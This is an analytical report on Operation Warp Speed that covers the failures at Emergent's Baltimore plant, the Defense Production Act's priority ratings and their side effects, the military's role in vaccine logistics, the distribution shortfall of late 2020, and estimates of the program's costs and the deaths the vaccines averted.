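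| June 2020 | De Notaristefani, for Warp Speed | "Significant" risks in staffing and compliance |
| June to July 2020 | BARDA | Three "critical" findings, including one on control of microbes |
| September 2020 | FDA | Practices still below the standards |

On June 11 the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Yet in July HHS awarded the company another $30 million to reserve more space. In August Kadlec's office sought a priority rating for its contracts, arguing that Emergent had the necessary experience.

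In its July and August reports to HHS, the company said that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. Rejected batches were another warning sign. Between September and December 2020 the plant lost 15 batches, equivalent to about 61 million doses. By April 2021 a third of AstraZeneca's commercial batches had failed. Officials could have seen the problem well before March by checking each month how many batches the plant had started and how many had passed.

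Officials could not see some of the evidence. In June 2020 Emergent's head of manufacturing, Sean Kirk, wrote privately that saying the company's quality department had "room to improve" was "a huge understatement." The company later gave him a $100,000 special bonus for his work that year. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags that marked two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine as having a possible quality problem, then put them back that evening. A consultant to Emergent wrote that they did this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

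Emergent defended itself, in comments quoted by Good Morning America, by saying that regulators had visited its facilities dozens of times and that it had invited FDA staff to Bayview when no inspection was required. The investigators worked for Democratic committee leaders and were examining a contract that a Republican administration had signed, so their emphasis deserves some caution. But the FDA reached similar conclusions in its own inspections, and regulators in the European Union, Canada and South Africa found serious faults at the plant in 2022.

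Kadlec, the official responsible for the award, told the investigators that nobody had informed him of the April findings before the award or of the later audits, which he called "kind of a big deal." Emergent had paid him $120,000 a year as a consultant from 2012 to 2015. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis said that this raised questions about his role, though it did not show that the payments influenced the award.

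Officials had reason to use an imperfect factory because few others were available. They could have reduced the risk by making the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines in separate plants, requiring experienced supervisors before production began, and paying the monthly fee only while the plant met federal standards. The contract already required Emergent to keep the plant ready to meet those standards. After the contamination in March 2021, the government stopped the AstraZeneca work, put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant and withheld $18.5 million of the $27 million monthly fee.

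Those measures came too late to save the plant, and they might not have been enough even in 2020. All 15 batches that Emergent made after the restart were unusable, despite the closer supervision. Bayview had spent more than eight years mainly on research and development, and Emergent told the FDA that during the pandemic it had "operated at full capacity for the first time." Slaoui told BioCentury that an idle factory is useless in an emergency because it lacks a validated process and trained workers. He proposed a permanent network of plants that would continuously make vaccines against possible pandemic viruses and could switch to a new vaccine when needed.

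## Putting government orders first with the Defense Production Act

Federal money helped vaccine companies expand, but when several plants needed the same bags and filters, the Defense Production Act gave officials a say in who got them first. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure industrial supplies for the military, and later widened its definition of national defense to include preparing for other emergencies. Its 2018 renewal ran until September 30, 2025, but the act is still in use. President Trump invoked it in 2026 to speed up munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war*.

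### How a priority rating works

The president has the power to put priority ratings on orders, and a 2012 executive order divides that power among six departments by subject. HHS covers health resources, such as drugs and medical devices, and the Commerce Department covers most industrial goods. A department can use ratings only for a program that the Defense, Energy or Homeland Security secretary has declared in writing to be necessary or appropriate for national defense.

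The current HHS rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024). Warp Speed's orders came under a 2015 version that imposed the same main duties. The economist Chad Bown explains how the orders worked in practice in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (2022).

A rated order must carry a code for its priority level and program, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense. If any of these is missing, the order is unrated, and a supplier that treats it as rated has no legal protection against customers whose orders it delays, according to the Department of Commerce's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025).

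Rated orders have two priority levels. An order rated DO goes ahead of unrated orders, and an order rated DX goes ahead of both. In 2018 only 13 Defense Department programs had a DX rating, including Air Force One and the Minuteman III nuclear missile. Warp Speed's vaccine contracts were rated DO, the same as ordinary military orders, so they had no precedence over them.

A supplier must accept a rated order and rearrange its work to deliver on time, even if customers who ordered earlier have to wait. It cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. The supplier normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but under the current rules an emergency order can require an answer within hours.

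The grounds for refusal are narrow. A supplier may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply or cannot do. It may also refuse an order from a company that makes the same item itself. A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but prior commitments to unrated customers do not justify a later date.

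Suppose a factory makes 1,000 bioreactor bags a week and has promised 4,000 to an unrated customer in four weeks. A vaccine company then places a DO order for 2,000 bags due in two weeks, and the factory has to make those first. The next day another vaccine company places a DO order for 2,000 bags with the same due date. The factory must reject that date, because meeting it would interfere with a rated order it has already accepted, and offer delivery at the end of week four. The unrated customer gets its last bags at the end of week eight, four weeks late, and the factory has made the same 8,000 bags it would have made in eight weeks without the ratings.

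A company with a rated order must put the same rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers, and they must do the same with theirs. A rating on a vaccine contract can therefore reach a firm that has never dealt with the government. A company cannot use its rating to get more supplies than it needs or to get them sooner than it needs them, and it needs special permission to use the rating for production equipment.

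The act protects suppliers from liability for damages that result from complying with a rated order, so the delayed customer in the example could not recover its losses from the factory. A company that ignores a rated order faces jail or a $10,000 fine, an amount that dates from 1950. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates use of the act, asked Congress in 2024 to raise the fine to $100,000, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act*, an audit published in June 2025.

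### Ratings for the vaccine companies

Companies had received 18 ratings since August, according to *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, which the Defense Department's media service, DVIDS, published on December 31, 2020. GAO had described the 18 as supply contracts for vaccine companies. The department's list is broader, covering all six vaccine developers, makers of COVID-19 treatments such as Eli Lilly, and suppliers such as the glassmaker Corning.

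The developers got their ratings at different times, as Bown's list of federal contracts shows.

| Developer | Rating added | Rating removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | September 8, 2020 | |
| Novavax | September 10, 2020 | June 4, 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson | September 21, 2020 | |
| AstraZeneca | October 28, 2020 | June 4, 2021 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | By December 2020 | June 4, 2021 |
| Pfizer | December 22, 2020 | |

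Gregory Gillette, the program's senior counsel, told DVIDS that officials approved a rating only after "fully understanding the benefits and the second and third order effects" of putting one contract ahead of others. Officials also had to make sure that companies used their ratings only for U.S. government orders, since several of the larger companies were also selling vaccine abroad. Captain Brian Durant, the Navy officer who led the program's manufacturing work, trained the companies in the rules. He said his team would trace a vaccine's supply chain down to the firm that made a custom screw for a machine in the plant.

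The article describes a careful process, but it came from the department that ran the program. It does not report how many requests officials turned down or what harm they expected from the ones they approved.

Vaccine manufacturers with priority ratings said the ratings helped keep their supplies steady, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021). One also warned that ratings could reduce supplies for other lifesaving products, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. GAO did not interview the customers whose orders had to wait.

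Priority ratings helped less when competing buyers all had them. Early in the pandemic, more than 10 companies with rated contracts for ventilators and N95 masks were trying to buy the same scarce fabric. HHS officials had to help them find other suppliers and other ways of making it. A similar problem later affected vaccine supplies. The chief executive of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, said in January 2021 that his company was in almost daily contact with military officers and vaccine makers about how to divide its supplies.

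Bown doubts that officials could divide supplies efficiently, because they did not know which vaccines the FDA would authorize. Three of the five developers that had ratings by early December still had not won authorization a year later, and Pfizer, which won it first, had no rating.

### Pfizer asks for help

When Pfizer agreed in July 2020 to sell its first 100 million doses, it refused a rated contract, which would have obliged it to put the U.S. government ahead of its other customers. It already owned the plants it needed, and it made room in them by moving some existing medicines to outside contractors. Officials probably could not have forced a rating on the company, because suppliers may refuse orders for things they do not supply and Pfizer did not yet have a COVID-19 vaccine to sell.

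Because Pfizer refused the rating, it could not place rated orders with its own suppliers, while Moderna and most of the other developers could from the autumn. Officials also knew less about Pfizer's supply chain. Its contract, unlike those of the other five developers, did not allow the government to station a federal official in the plant to observe production.

Pfizer then had trouble getting materials. Bown suggests this may have been because the other vaccine companies had priority. Pfizer was also falling behind on deliveries. On December 14, three days after the FDA authorized the vaccine, chief executive Albert Bourla said on CNBC that Pfizer had asked the government to use the act to help.

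The government also wanted more vaccine at the time. In a contract signed on December 22, Pfizer agreed to supply another 100 million doses, with an option for 400 million more, and got a DO rating that covered raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies. The rating may have been the most valuable thing Pfizer gained from the negotiations, since the price per dose barely changed. The published contract does not show whether either side insisted on its own request before agreeing to the other's.

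The December rating turned out to be too narrow, so on February 5, 2021, the Biden administration extended it to filling pumps and filtration units, equipment that a rating does not normally cover.

Pfizer's case shows that a rating can help a company as well as compel it. A rating obliges a vaccine company to fill government orders first, but it also lets the company go ahead of other buyers when it orders supplies. Pfizer could do without that privilege in July, when it had spare plants and no product, but needed it by December, when it had a product and too few materials. If officials had persuaded Pfizer to accept a rating in the summer, it might have had fewer shortages that winter, though this is uncertain because it would still have been competing with five other rated developers for the same supplies.

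### The patients who lost their place

In December 2020, Catalent, a contract manufacturer that filled vials at a plant in Bloomington, Indiana, received a rated order. To make room for a COVID-19 vaccine, it had to break a contract with Horizon Therapeutics and cancel slots reserved for Tepezza. Tepezza was the only FDA-approved treatment for thyroid eye disease, which can cause bulging eyes and double vision.

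Horizon announced the shortage on December 17 and stopped starting new patients so that those already on the drug could use what remained. It also postponed two clinical trials, according to the trade publication Fierce Pharma. The shortage ended in April 2021, after the FDA allowed Horizon to make the drug in larger batches.

About 2,000 people taking Tepezza in the third quarter of 2020 may have gone without it for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One of them, Vicki Grant of Minnesota, had received six of her eight doses. By the end of March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways. Other patients were having surgery for eye problems that the drug might have treated.

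The figure of 2,000 is rough. A full course is eight infusions, three weeks apart, which takes 21 weeks, so many people who were on the drug between July and September would have finished by mid-December. But the figure leaves out people who were waiting to start.

Whether displacing Tepezza was worthwhile depends partly on which vaccine took its slots. Both Moderna and Johnson & Johnson used the plant, and Fierce Pharma could not find out which had displaced the drug. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine the day after Horizon's announcement, so every vial could be used at once. COVID-19 was killing tens of thousands of Americans a month, and even a modest number of extra Moderna doses would probably have justified interrupting treatment for 2,000 people with a serious but rarely fatal disease. The FDA did not authorize Johnson & Johnson's vaccine until February 27, 2021, so if that vaccine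 took the slots, Tepezza patients went without their drug while it sat in storage.

The act protected Catalent from claims, so Horizon and its patients bore the harm from the shortage. Terry Smith, a doctor who helped develop Tepezza, told CIDRAP that the shortage was not ideal but the reasons for it were understandable. Officials could have reduced the harm by asking, before approving the rating, which medicines shared the plant and whether patients had an alternative. Gillette's account suggests that they asked such questions, in which case they either accepted the Tepezza shortage or did not foresee it.

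### Complaints from abroad

Foreign manufacturers depended on American suppliers for some of the same materials. In April 2021 the chief executive of the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine, accused the Biden administration of an "export embargo." The heads of CureVac in Germany, Biological E. in India and Novavax also complained, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, accused the United States of banning exports of vaccine ingredients.

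Bown says that this charge was wrong, because the United States had not banned the exports and American suppliers kept shipping materials to Indian vaccine makers. But the charge was partly right about the law's effect. Suppliers had to fill rated orders first, and Warp Speed's companies could use their ratings only for American doses. When materials ran short, Indian plants had to wait until suppliers had filled the rated American orders.

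Some of the delay would have happened without any ratings. ABEC, which makes bioreactors and their bags, quoted customers 16 to 18 weeks for bags in May 2021, and many of those customers said they were waiting 10 to 12 months. Bown argues that a foreign manufacturer that had missed its delivery targets could easily blame Washington instead of the worldwide shortage.

American officials could not easily judge whose need was greatest, because they knew from the rated contracts what Warp Speed's developers required but had no such information about plants in Europe and India. They began working with the European Commission in March 2021 and with India in April, and they sent some supplies to the Serum Institute and CureVac. On June 4 the government removed the priority ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had an authorized vaccine in the United States. Foreign complaints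 contributed to that decision, which let suppliers treat those companies like any other customer.

### Why Europe and India overtook the United States

In February 2021 the United States became the first economy outside China to make 100 million doses available. The European Union passed US cumulative output in May, and India did in June. By the end of the year European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion, and US plants about 1 billion. These figures come from the data company Airfinity and only approximate production, because they count doses delivered to countries.

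Bown explains that Warp Speed contracted for enough doses to vaccinate Americans, and that supply was in sight by March 2021. President Biden announced on March 11 that every adult would be eligible by May 1. The government could then have offered Pfizer and Moderna new contracts that paid them to build capacity for the rest of the world. In July it bought 500 million Pfizer doses to donate abroad, but that order apparently did not depend on any expansion, so it waited behind earlier orders. The companies had little reason to build much more themselves, because factories sized for the whole world would stand idle once the pandemic ended.

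The contracts may also have discouraged companies from expanding production in the United States, because the government owned the first doses made there and companies did not know when they could export. Pfizer and Moderna added much more capacity in Europe, and by the end of 2021 European plants had supplied nearly three times as many Pfizer-BioNTech doses as American plants. Contamination at Emergent's Baltimore plant also eliminated a large part of the planned American supply.

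Bown thinks the rules on rated orders may have worsened the shortage of materials. If suppliers expected to fill rated orders for a long time at a price that was too low, they had less reason to invest in new production lines. The regulation's wording weakens this argument because it only forbids charging more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, so a supplier could still raise its price for everyone. But the rule does prevent buyers from bidding for priority, so suppliers could not earn the premium that urgent customers would have paid.

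Bown would have preferred contracts that paid suppliers to expand. The government signed one in October 2020, giving Cytiva $32 million to make more bioreactors, mixing bags and other materials. He considers it helpful but probably too small. Officials could not have known that early which materials would run short, especially for mRNA vaccines, which nobody had made on a commercial scale. Companies also added to the problem. AstraZeneca planned to use the same equipment in all 20 plants making its vaccine, which helped keep the product consistent but made every plant dependent on one supplier, Pall.

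He does not estimate how much each cause mattered, and India's case shows there were other causes. The Indian government offered its vaccine makers no subsidies until April 2021, yet the Serum Institute alone made 40% more doses that year than all U.S. plants combined.

The United States also did not fail by the program's own standard when it fell behind other producers. Pfizer and Moderna had supplied it with more than 360 million doses by the end of June 2021, and more than half of the year's American output went abroad. Bown criticizes the country for using its head start in fighting a worldwide pandemic mainly to supply itself.

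### What the auditors could not trace

GAO found in November 2020 that agencies were not consistently recording their priority ratings. The main federal contracts database had no field for them, and no rule required agencies to report them. Nobody could search one source to see which contracts had ratings, or study whether the ratings worked. In July 2021 the White House budget office set up a web page to collect the ratings on COVID-19 contracts. By then agencies had placed most of the 73 ratings that GAO eventually counted for the pandemic response.

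| Type of supply | Ratings, March 2020 to September 2021 |
|---|---|
| Masks, ventilators and other medical supplies | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies, such as vials and syringes | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 17 |
| Diagnostic tests | 11 |
| Total | 73 |

Part of the problem was HHS's inexperience. The Defense Department rates all its procurement contracts, but HHS had rarely used ratings before the pandemic, and GAO counted only 82 HHS ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. HHS created an office for the act in June 2020 and later wrote a template to help staff judge how a proposed rating would affect other contracts and suppliers. Agencies also began meeting to compare needs. In one case they discussed whether rated orders of liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave too little for water treatment plants and space launch sites.

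GAO's testimony *Defense Production Act* (2025) reported that agencies had addressed most of GAO's earlier recommendations on the act. But the audit published the same day described two gaps that a better database would not close. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies generally know when they have placed a rating, but not whether the company had to delay other customers' orders to fill theirs. Industry representatives said that ratings sometimes did not reach suppliers further down the chain because companies did not know they had to pass them on.

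The government cannot calculate how much its priority ratings harmed other buyers. The Tepezza shortage became public because Horizon announced it. Bown says no one knows how many other contracts companies broke to fill rated orders. A simple remedy would be to require any company that delays an unrated medical order to report the product and the length of the delay to the agency that issued the rating.

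### What a rating cannot order

Bown also concludes that using the act to force Pfizer and Moderna to expand in 2021 would have achieved little. He reads the rules as requiring a company to supply only as much as it had in the previous two years. The regulation applies that limit only to goods that a company makes for its own use, but his conclusion still holds because a supplier must reject a rated order if it cannot meet the delivery date. The government therefore cannot use one to get more than a factory is able to make.

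The act contains a stronger power, called allocation, which lets officials order a company to stop making a product or to use a facility for another purpose. The government issued only one allocation order between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, in April 2020, to keep protective equipment in the country. HHS used it to make two companies sell their imported face masks to the department.

Priority ratings apply to work that a company can already do. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may impose them only on someone he finds "capable" of performing the contract, and may not impose them on employment contracts. The rules for health resources cover services needed to develop a product, so a rating could move a vaccine company's samples to the front of the queue at a laboratory that already sells the tests it needs. But a rated order has to name a product or service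 and a delivery date, which is impossible for a discovery that scientists have yet to make. This limit also matters for proposals to use the act on AI laboratories. It did not hinder Warp Speed, because the developers had chosen their technologies before they had ratings. A company with no mRNA technology in 2020 could have refused a rated order for an mRNA vaccine because it did not supply one.

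## Using the military to plan and deliver

By late 2020 Warp Speed's officials had to get vials of easily spoiled vaccine from a few factories to thousands of clinics. HHS had the scientists for the program but too few contracting officers, supply planners and people used to running a nationwide operation against a deadline, so it borrowed them from the Defense Department.

### What the Defense Department brought

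The program borrowed a small group of about 100 service members and defense civilians, according to Perna's Senate testimony, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021). Hundreds of HHS staff also worked on the program, mostly from within their own agencies.

The military helped by approving contracts quickly. Officials in the Pentagon office that buys defenses against biological weapons told GAO that their senior leaders sat in on working meetings and stood ready to review contract documents as soon as they arrived. The officials estimated that this cut months from the usual process. But the office was short of staff. It had only 10 to 12 employees directly supporting the program, working longer hours, until it got permission in about May 2021 to add roughly 75 employees and contractors. The government had already ordered 1.2 billion doses by then.

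Each developer also had a coordination team of specialists from several agencies. Every agency except the FDA had to tell the team's leader before contacting the company, according to the Institute for Progress, and the program's leaders discouraged staff from mentioning their home agency in meetings. Representatives of two companies told GAO that at first they had to report the same information several times to different officials and could not tell who was making the decisions.

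The planners mapped each step of manufacturing and its likely points of failure while the trials were still running. They also held weekly sessions with the CDC and the states to rehearse distribution. Their master schedule covered hundreds of tasks, from clinical trials to shipments, but GAO's auditors found that it often did not show which tasks depended on which others. The auditors could not identify a valid critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which determines the earliest possible finish. Officials therefore could not reliably use the schedule to work out how a delay at one factory would affect deliveries. The rehearsals and daily calls probably did more than the schedule to keep the work on time.

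### From the allocation to the clinic

Each week federal officials divided the available doses among 64 jurisdictions (the states, the territories and a few large cities) in proportion to their adult populations. Five federal bodies, including the prison system and the veterans' health service, got their own shares. A jurisdiction could not order more than its share, so if its hospitals and pharmacies asked for more, it had to turn down the excess.

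State officials looked up their allocations in Tiberius, a database the program built because no federal system showed the whole path of a dose. Tiberius combined data from hundreds of separate systems, including those that vaccine companies and states used, and covered supply, orders, deliveries and injections. Program officials estimated that keeping it running would cost about $32 million a year.

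The drug wholesaler McKesson was the central distributor for Moderna's vaccine and later Johnson & Johnson's, and it also sent out the supplies for giving the shots. Pfizer shipped its own vaccine directly to hospitals and other sites because the doses had to stay at about −70°C. The program's operations center tracked shipments and arranged fresh dry ice. Three Pacific island nations that get their vaccines through the U.S. program received no Pfizer doses because of the cold storage required.

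Package size also affected where each vaccine could go. According to GAO, Moderna's came in lots of 100 doses, while Pfizer's came in lots of 1,170 by February 2021. A small rural clinic could not use nearly that many doses quickly. Some jurisdictions had vaccine sent to a central site, where staff split it into smaller lots.

The government bought more than a billion needles and syringes and packed them into kits with alcohol pads, masks, face shields and any liquid needed to dilute the vaccine. It sent the kits out with the doses, free of charge. In January 2021 the FDA determined that a Pfizer vial held six doses instead of five, an increase of 20%, if the person giving the shots used a syringe that trapped less liquid.

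Deliveries of both mRNA vaccines began within 24 hours of authorization, as planned. The Department of Defense reported that the program allocated 7.9 million doses to more than 3,700 places in one December week. Perna testified that by late February the program had delivered more than 75 million doses with a success rate above 99%. That rate is the program's own measure of shipping and does not count shots given.

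### Twenty million by the end of December

In December 2020 the program's leaders expected to distribute 20 million vaccines that month and 60 million doses in January, according to the U.S. Army's *Operation Warp Speed leaders say 20 million COVID-19 vaccines may be available* (2020). The administration had also pledged to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year. CBS News' *The COVID vaccine rollout is falling millions of doses short* reports that in late December officials changed the pledge to making doses available.

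The year-end results depended on what officials counted.

| Measure | Millions |
|---|---|
| People the administration pledged to vaccinate by the end of December | 20 |
| Doses allocated by the end of December | 20 |
| Doses delivered by the end of December, by the program's count | 14 |
| Doses shipped by December 30, by the CDC's count | 12.4 |
| People who had received a first dose by December 30, by the CDC's count | 2.8 |

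The allocation and delivery figures come from DVIDS, and the CDC's counts come from Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout*. Perna told the Senate that the program had delivered more than 20 million doses by the end of 2020. He was probably using the number allocated, which includes doses still in the warehouse.

By the CDC's counts, the country fell 17.2 million people short of the pledge. About 7.6 million of that shortfall came from doses that had not shipped, and 9.6 million from doses that had shipped but had not been recorded as given. Some of those 9.6 million had already been given, because providers had three days to report a shot and jurisdictions had another day to check the report. At a briefing on December 30, Slaoui did not dispute the overall picture. Becker's Hospital Review's *Operation Warp Speed chief on vaccine distribution* quotes him as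 saying, "We know that it should be better."

### Why the last step lagged

The share of doses used rose quickly in the new year, but this overstates the improvement, because early in a campaign most doses have only just arrived. Dividing the unused doses by the average number shipped each week in the preceding period gives a fairer comparison.

| Date | Doses distributed (millions) | Doses given (millions) | Share given | Unused doses, in weeks of shipments |
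|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2020 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 23% | 1.9 |
| January 14, 2021 | 30.6 | 11.1 | 36% | 2.3 |
| March 27, 2021 | 180.6 | 147.8 | 82% | 1.6 |

On this measure, the backlog grew during the first half of January and had shrunk by about a third by late March. The holidays may explain some of the early delay, but not the backlog's growth in January.

The program's responsibility ended when the doses arrived. Perna told the Senate that giving the shots was outside its mission, though it helped by placing officers with the CDC in Atlanta and arranging for pharmacy chains to vaccinate people in nursing homes. State and local health departments had to organize most of the other vaccinations while tracing contacts and doing other pandemic work, and hospitals had to give shots while treating a winter surge of patients.

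States and other jurisdictions had little money to prepare for vaccinations. Before the first shots, the CDC had made about $340 million available to them, or roughly a dollar per American. HHS had scheduled $140 million of that for December 15, the day after vaccinations began. By contrast, the government had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, mostly to the vaccine companies. In late December, Congress provided much more money for vaccination, and in January HHS announced over $3 billion in awards, but this came too late to hire and train staff before the first doses arrived.

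Health officials also did not know how much vaccine was coming, and a county could not book people into a clinic without knowing whether it would have doses for them. GAO compared the first two weekly allocations in 55 jurisdictions and found that the second was more than 25% smaller for Pfizer's vaccine in 51 of them and about 65% smaller for Moderna's in 54. American Oversight's *Challenges in U.S. Vaccine Distribution* reports that federal officials had not allowed for the time that quality checks take. Perna acknowledged a "miscommunication" with the states, CBS News reported.

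The rules then changed during the campaign. On January 12 Azar urged states to open vaccination to everyone aged 65 and over, when many were still vaccinating health workers and people in nursing homes. He also said the government would release doses it had held back for second shots, so some states expected larger deliveries. Three days later he said there was no such stockpile. Azar had also announced that states' shares would soon depend on how fast they used their doses and how many older residents they had, but in February officials said they would allocate by adult population.

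Representatives of local health departments told GAO that the federal planning exercises had focused on the states and left out some local departments. The program therefore rehearsed vaccine delivery thoroughly but did not rehearse vaccination with many of the people who would run the clinics. GAO had recommended in September 2020 that HHS set a date for a national plan covering both distribution and vaccination. Such a plan might have exposed the shortage of money and staff early enough to fix it, though it could not have increased the vaccine supply.

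The federal government later took on part of the last step itself. It began supplying pharmacies directly in February 2021, and by late March the Federal Emergency Management Agency had set up vaccination centers with ten states, the largest designed to give 6,000 doses a day.

### Officers in charge of a health program

The news site STAT obtained an organization chart of the program from July 30, 2020. About 60 of the program's roughly 90 leaders were military officials, including at least four generals, and many had never worked in health care or vaccine development, according to Reuters' *Trump's Operation Warp Speed document shows big military involvement* (2020).

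Critics worried mainly that people without medical training would lead decisions that needed it, and that a new set of leaders would add more layers to an already complicated system. Pink Sheet's *Too Many Generals?* raised the second concern. The trade publication also reported that members of Congress wanted HHS to explain why it had removed BARDA scientists from leading roles on vaccine contracts.

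Paul Mango, the HHS official, replied that the CDC had never had to handle some of the logistics. "Why not bring the best logisticians in the world into the equation?" he asked in comments to STAT, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Military personnel make up lion's share of Operation Warp Speed leaders*. He added that most of the scientists worked for the drug companies and so did not appear on the chart. The chart also left out some 600 HHS officials and nearly everyone at the FDA, which, to protect its independence, had barred most of its staff from taking part, according to the STAT report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Trump's Operation Warp Speed COVID-19 Vaccine Development Program Dominated by Military Personnel* (2020).

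Mango's reply holds up well for 2020, when scientists designed the trials and the FDA judged the results. The officers' clearest mistake was in their own field, when they told states to expect doses that were not ready to ship. The reply holds up less well for 2021 because, under the April 2021 memorandum, a Defense Department official directed the development and testing of vaccines, although HHS officials still led the team for each company. By then the FDA had authorized three vaccines.

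The worry about displaced scientists is harder to dismiss. Military logistics officers could fill a gap at HHS while BARDA's specialists, who already knew the companies and their products, stayed in charge of technical contracts.

### Handing the work back

Before their partnership dissolved at the end of 2021, the Defense Department and HHS divided its work into nine areas. In most of them, Defense staff trained their replacements for about a month, then stayed to assist while HHS took the lead.

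GAO's January 2022 audit found that HHS did not have enough skilled people to replace the ones who were leaving. HHS had assessed its staffing in seven of the nine areas. It had enough people in three of them but no strategy for filling the gaps in the other four. It needed several more contractors for the security of vaccine supplies. It also lacked logistics and communication specialists for supply, production and distribution, and had hired a contractor to provide them. On December 1, with a month left, HHS was still waiting for the contractor's staff and had not taken over any of the work in that area.

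The gap appeared while the Omicron variant was driving cases to record levels and HHS was distributing boosters and children's doses. HHS insisted that it was ready, and a spokesperson said it had "successfully" completed the handover on January 1, according to Rappler's *Congressional watchdog warns health agency unprepared to take over COVID-19 vaccine program*. GAO was concerned about the risk of disruption but did not identify any shipment that had arrived late because the officers had left.

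HHS kept some of what the military had built. The CDC took over Tiberius, and the Defense Department continued to help with purchasing. The planners were harder to keep because their careers were in the Defense Department. The CAG's review of lessons learned covered only its own staff, and it had no plan to ask the vaccine companies what had worked, though HHS later asked them.

HHS eventually replaced the borrowed staff. In June 2023 it approved a hiring plan for the office that had inherited the work, and by November 2024 it had made the office's temporary positions permanent, according to GAO's follow-up. HHS finished its vaccine planning in late 2023.

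## Measuring what the program achieved and cost

By the time HHS had taken over the last of the military's work, most American adults had received a vaccine, and several research teams had estimated that the shots prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths. But these estimates cover all vaccination, and the country would have had some vaccine without Operation Warp Speed because Pfizer was already developing one. The program's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in a slower campaign without it, which nobody could observe.

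### What the program spent

GAO's *The Funding* puts federal commitments to the six vaccine companies at roughly $13 billion by December 31, 2020. Awards from March to June generally paid for development, and those from July to October for manufacturing or first doses. By mid-March 2021 the total for developing, making and distributing the vaccines had reached at least $20 billion, largely because the government had ordered more from Pfizer and Moderna. The total is a minimum because GAO could not find the amounts of two distribution awards in the contracts database. Agencies had also committed almost $2 billion to antibody treatments by the end of 2020.

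Most later accounts use $18 billion, an estimate of the program's budget that Bloomberg reported and D'Souza and colleagues repeat in their draft. About $10 billion came from the CARES Act, including $6.5 billion for BARDA and $3 billion for the National Institutes of Health. Officials moved the rest from other health programs. They took $6 billion from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, which was buying protective equipment and ventilators. They also took $700 million from the CDC, including $300 million meant for an advertising campaign. These sums total about $16.7 billion, so the draft leaves a little over $1 billion unexplained. Kadlec and Mango's higher figures of $26 billion to $30 billion may include purchases that the other estimates leave out.

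The $700 million that the program took from the CDC was about twice what the agency had made available, before the first shots, to help states and other jurisdictions prepare for vaccinations. The CDC might not have spent the money on clinics, but it was responsible for vaccination, the step that later went worst.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Gupta, Cantor and colleagues estimated in *Vaccinations Against COVID-19 May Have Averted Up To 140,000 Deaths* (2021) that vaccination was associated with 139,393 fewer COVID-19 deaths in the United States by May 9, 2021. The study period began on December 21, 2020, a week after the first shots. They took each state's vaccination data from Bloomberg's tracker and its deaths from the New York Times' database, then modeled how many people would have died without the vaccines.

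The method relies on states having vaccinated at different speeds. CIDRAP reported that West Virginia reached 10 doses per 100 adults on January 16 and Idaho did so on February 4. If deaths fell more in states that vaccinated faster, the vaccines are a likely reason. The average state had about five fewer deaths per 10,000 adults than the model predicted without vaccines, and the reduction ranged from 1.1 in Hawaii to 11.7 in New York. The range probably reflects how much disease each state had as well as how well it ran its campaign, because vaccines prevent few deaths where few people are catching the virus.

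The researchers warned that it is hard to establish cause from such a comparison. States gave their first doses to the people most likely to die, and the study could not separate the effect of vaccines from that of immunity after infection or of people staying home. It also did not distinguish people who had received one dose from those who had received two. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, gives totals of 550,000 deaths with vaccination and 709,000 without it, a difference of 159,000. Those rounded totals do not match the study's estimate of 139,393, which is the safer figure to use.

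Other estimates are higher. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* simulated the epidemic with and without vaccines up to June 30, 2021, and estimated that vaccination saved 240,797 lives, with a range from 200,665 to 281,230. In the simulation without vaccines, the Alpha variant caused a new wave in April that killed more than 4,400 people a day at its peak. *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* estimated that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths by the end of September. It counted only vaccinated adults who were directly protected, not people protected indirectly by slower spread, which helps explain why its estimate is no higher despite covering a longer period.

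Gupta and colleagues valued the lives saved at between $625 billion and $1.4 trillion, using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Dividing by the estimated 139,393 deaths averted gives about $4.5 million and $10 million per death, so the range reflects different values assigned to a life, not uncertainty about the number of deaths. The draft by D'Souza and colleagues cites the same study for "nearly $2 trillion" in benefits, which is more than the study's upper figure, and describes the vaccines as funded by Warp Speed. The study compared vaccination with no vaccination, counting even Pfizer's doses, and did not test the effect of Warp Speed funding.

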